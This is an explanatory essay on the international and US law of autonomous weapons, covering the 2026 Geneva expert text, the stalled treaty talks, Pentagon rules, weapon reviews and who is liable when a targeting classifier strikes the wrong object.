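The ICRC's main precedent is the law on landmines. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, when they required measures such as fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided these measures were not enough for mines that people set off and agreed to ban those in 1997, but anti-vehicle mines remain legal. The later ban on cluster munitions similarly exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition detects and attacks a single object and meets other conditions.

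The ICRC considers bans most effective when states adopt them before anyone uses the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. But autonomous weapons have been in service for decades, so landmines are the closer comparison. The ban on anti-personnel mines greatly reduced the number of victims but did not eliminate the mines, partly because some military powers will not give them up before their potential enemies do.

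### What the Geneva text kept and lost

The UN expert group in Geneva met formally for 30 days over three years before adopting its text on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day, the chair explained that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a UN transcript. The chair said the definition covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as any tank in a valley, but not one that people send against a specific group they have already identified, such as a particular formation.

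This leaves some classification errors outside the definition. For example, if staff send a munition against a convoy they have identified, the munition may still have to distinguish the convoy's trucks from its ambulances.

The final text affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The chair later said that the text's safety measures depend on people being able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

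The July draft had gone further. According to the ICRC, it required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Each word corresponds to a problem with classifiers:

- Reliability concerns how often the classifier is wrong.
- Predictability concerns whether users can foresee how that rate will change in a new place.
- Traceability concerns whether investigators can reconstruct a mistake.
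- Explainability concerns whether anyone can find out that a network recognised the ground instead of the vehicle.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version refers to none of the four. The final version also omits earlier references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened widely supported provisions.

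The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that, the day before the text was adopted, the chair acknowledged that some delegations objected to terms with no agreed meaning in the laws of war. The objection has some merit, since "reliable" could mean that a weapon is wrong once in a hundred shots or once in ten thousand. But the laws of war already depend on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which have no exact meaning either. States could have defined reliability more closely instead of removing the term.

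The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS said states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed this rule too, explaining that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. He left the matter for possible future negotiations. Such a rule would apply earlier than the others, because it would stop a badly designed weapon before any army had it.

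France later listed other gaps, including reviews of modified weapons, technical standards for tests, and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant human control. Turkey also said the text did not require states to share source code or training data. Without access to these, outsiders would find it hard to check a state's claims about accuracy.

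### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

In November the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what to do with this text. By September, 76 states, 70 of them parties, had called for negotiations on a treaty. During the conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

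According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the proposal began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last night, it had become a plan to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions, and states would decide its legal force later. Russia reportedly still objected. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but Jurist describes the same outcome. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

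The states that wanted a treaty argued that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Austria wanted the law clarified so that countries would not each interpret it in their own way. It also said that another round of talks without a clear aim would not settle the open questions. Panama doubted that repeating ten years of discussion was worthwhile.

Russia replied that existing law fully applies and that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions. It believes autonomous weapons can reduce harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September its delegation had said experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

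Russia is right that the law already forbids attacks on civilians. Austria's complaint is also justified, because states that accept the same law, such as Norway and France, differ in how they describe the certainty an attacker must have about a target's status. The ICRC's proposed treaty would not settle that difference, but it would bar autonomous weapons from targeting people and dual-use objects, whose status is most often in doubt.

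Support for voluntary agreements has also fallen. More than 60 countries signed one on military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of 85 participants signed the next, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

Løvold concludes that states that want strong rules must now pursue them outside the convention. South Africa, which also wants a treaty, had warned that this could deepen divisions. A separate treaty could contain real prohibitions, as the mine ban treaty did, but the countries that make the most advanced weapons might not join it.

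### Control or judgment

Many supporters of a treaty call for "meaningful human control". American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Geneva group combined the two ideas, using "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in earlier drafts and "control and human judgment" later.

Suppose a commander sends a munition to search 5 km² for rocket launchers for 20 minutes, with no link to an operator. Under the American wording, the commander could exercise enough judgment by choosing the target profile, the area and the time. Under the ICRC's version of human control, the commander would also have to be sure no civilians were there, and the munition would have to disable itself afterwards. Neither version requires a person to look at each launcher before the munition attacks it.

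American diplomats made a good case for their wording in a 2018 paper, arguing that an operator may control every part of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment if he approves its suggestions by reflex. The Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, a decision support system, fit that description.

Judgment before launch can prevent errors in the profile and the choice of area, but it cannot correct a mistake about a particular vehicle. Control during the mission can stop such a false positive. A rule meant to reduce both kinds of error needs to require judgment and control. The Geneva text includes both words, but Turkey reads neither as creating a new legal standard.

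### Washington's rules

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to approve most new ones before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, whether the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions. This review addresses the drop in accuracy between tests and the field, but its effectiveness depends on how realistic the tests are.

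The main exemption from this approval covers supervised systems that fire on objects such as missiles to defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The exemption makes sense for Phalanx, which has a narrow task and little time to respond, but the Patriot shootdowns show that even defensive systems can misclassify aircraft.

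The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate levels", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In July 2026 Tan argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of overhauling them. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already tried to make the requirement more specific in June, in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The draft largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, but it would also require:

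| Provision | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| Supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and manual control as a fail-safe | A mistake that an operator notices before impact |
| Records of the data and logic behind target selection | A mistake that investigators could not otherwise explain |
| Tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt | Camouflage, decoys and other changes that ordinary tests miss |
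| A register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | A fault that recurs because nobody has counted the warnings |

If the register had existed before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, its records of near misses, such as false missile tracks, might have shown how often the computer was wrong. The rule about records would require domestically something close to the traceability that is no longer in the Geneva text. The draft would also ban the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, where a false alarm could do the most harm.

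The provisions the committee approved would bind the Pentagon only if both chambers of Congress passed them and the president signed the bill.

The draft would have the Pentagon's office for operational testing check the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Suppose full funding would pay for testing a weapon on 30,000 harmless objects, and a third of the funding would pay for 10,000 tests. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 tests without a false alarm would show that the false positive rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, while 10,000 would show only that it is probably below 3 in 10,000. The weaker result would not be enough to clear the weapon in the invented town.

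The Pentagon wants to field drones faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

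The new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law in time. The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. People may pilot many of these remotely, so the command's name does not mean that all its drones will choose their own targets. Still, more automatic attacks can lead to more mistakes even if the error rate falls, and the mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention accuracy or testing.

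### When a weapon needs a new review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers have to consider how an army would normally use the weapon, so one that detects tanks well in a desert might be approved for desert warfare but not for use in cities. Reviewers can therefore catch a weapon whose false positive rate is too high for its intended setting.

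The ICRC says that reviewers can do this only if they can understand and predict how the weapon functions. It also calls for a new review whenever a change, including one from machine learning, affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. By this standard, an army would have to review a weapon again each time engineers retrained its classifier. If suppliers sent a new model every week, as could happen in a war like Ukraine's, the army would have to do 52 reviews a year.

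Changes to a weapon's settings matter as well as changes to its software. In the earlier table of firing thresholds, lowering the threshold from "high" to "medium" raised the number of civilians killed from 3 to 20 with no change to the classifier's code. A review that approved the weapon without specifying a threshold, or at least a range, would have allowed either result.

The duty to review weapons doesn't bind every state. Turkey, which never joined the protocol, stated for the record that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. States review their own weapons and seldom publish the results. The ICRC considers these reviews essential but says they can't replace international limits, because countries disagree about what existing law requires.

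### Ukraine's rule for the final decision

Ukraine's official policy is to keep a person involved in the final decision to attack. An operator with a clear picture and enough time can stop a drone from attacking a tractor that its software has classified as a tank. But any weapon that needs approval for each attack loses the chance to hit targets when jamming cuts its link to the operator.

The 2024 test near Bakhmut, in which drones reportedly attacked without a link to an operator, appears to have broken the rule. It is unclear whether the government had approved an exception. Russia's use of drones without radio links will add to the pressure to relax the policy.

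### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict how armies use their products. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out using it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

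Amodei said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but he argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability.

The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not dictate how the military may lawfully act. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while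 it considered the case.

The government has a fair point that elected officials, not companies, should decide defence policy. But its assurance offered little protection against future use, because "any lawful use" would include fully autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 allows once officials approve them.

Amodei's argument fits the evidence that classifiers can be confident and wrong in unfamiliar conditions, although most of that evidence concerns image and radar classifiers, not models like Claude. The argument would no longer apply if models became reliable enough, but someone would still have to decide how reliable that is. The restriction also covers only Anthropic's own products, and nothing suggests that a weapon needs a large language model to recognise a target such as a fuel tank. The Russian drones found in Zaporizhzhia carried small commercial computers.

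### Who answers for a false positive

States broadly agree that a machine cannot bear responsibility. The U.S. government's *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) says that people remain responsible for their decisions when they use a weapon with autonomous functions. But this principle does not ensure that a court could punish anyone or that a victim would be compensated.

| Who might answer | What someone would usually have to show | Why a false positive may go unpunished |
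|---|---|---|
| Commander | Criminal intent or knowledge | The commander meant to hit a tank and did not foresee this mistake |
| State | A breach of the laws of war | An honest mistake after all feasible precautions may not be a breach |
| Manufacturer | A defect, and a court willing to hear the claim | The Geneva text gives companies no responsibility |

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Others hold that existing law is enough, because the commander who deploys a weapon remains responsible for taking precautions. These positions are partly compatible. Sending a poorly tested weapon into a crowded town may well breach the duty to take precautions, but it doesn't prove the intent that a war crimes conviction may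 require.

Error rates make intent harder to judge. Suppose a commander launches 100 munitions at what their software classifies as tanks, knowing from tests that 5% of their attacks hit something harmless. If the errors are independent, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one wrong strike. The commander knows the munitions will almost certainly hit something like a civilian's car or tractor, but he doesn't know which one and isn't trying to hit it.

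A prosecutor would struggle to call this an intentional attack on civilians. If 98% of the strikes were wrong instead, as in the invented town, it would be hard to believe that he was aiming at tanks. The law has no agreed error rate at which a mistake becomes an indiscriminate attack. Courts also differ on the state of mind they require. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

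This gives armies a reason not to test. A commander who has seen careful test results can't claim he didn't know the risk, while one whose army never tested the weapon in a town might be able to. A rule that treats failure to test as a breach in itself would remove that advantage. Article 36 comes close to such a rule for the states it binds, but it requires only a legal review and doesn't specify how many tests are enough.

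States can pay victims without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, but did not accept legal liability. Such payments depend on a government's willingness and on diplomatic pressure, which a farmer's family in a remote village can seldom bring to bear.

Suing the manufacturer can be even harder. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from liability if they build equipment to precise specifications the government has approved and warn the government of dangers it doesn't know about. If an army chose the target profile and the threshold, the manufacturer could argue that the army caused the mistake. The army might reply that the classifier was less accurate than the manufacturer promised, and the family would need the weapon's records to find out who was right.

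Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. One possible version would make the state compensate every civilian whom its autonomous weapons wrongly target, regardless of fault. The state could then recover the money from a manufacturer that had misstated the error rate. Compensation would not depend on proving what a commander intended, but it would still require establishing which weapon had fired and what it had mistaken for a target.
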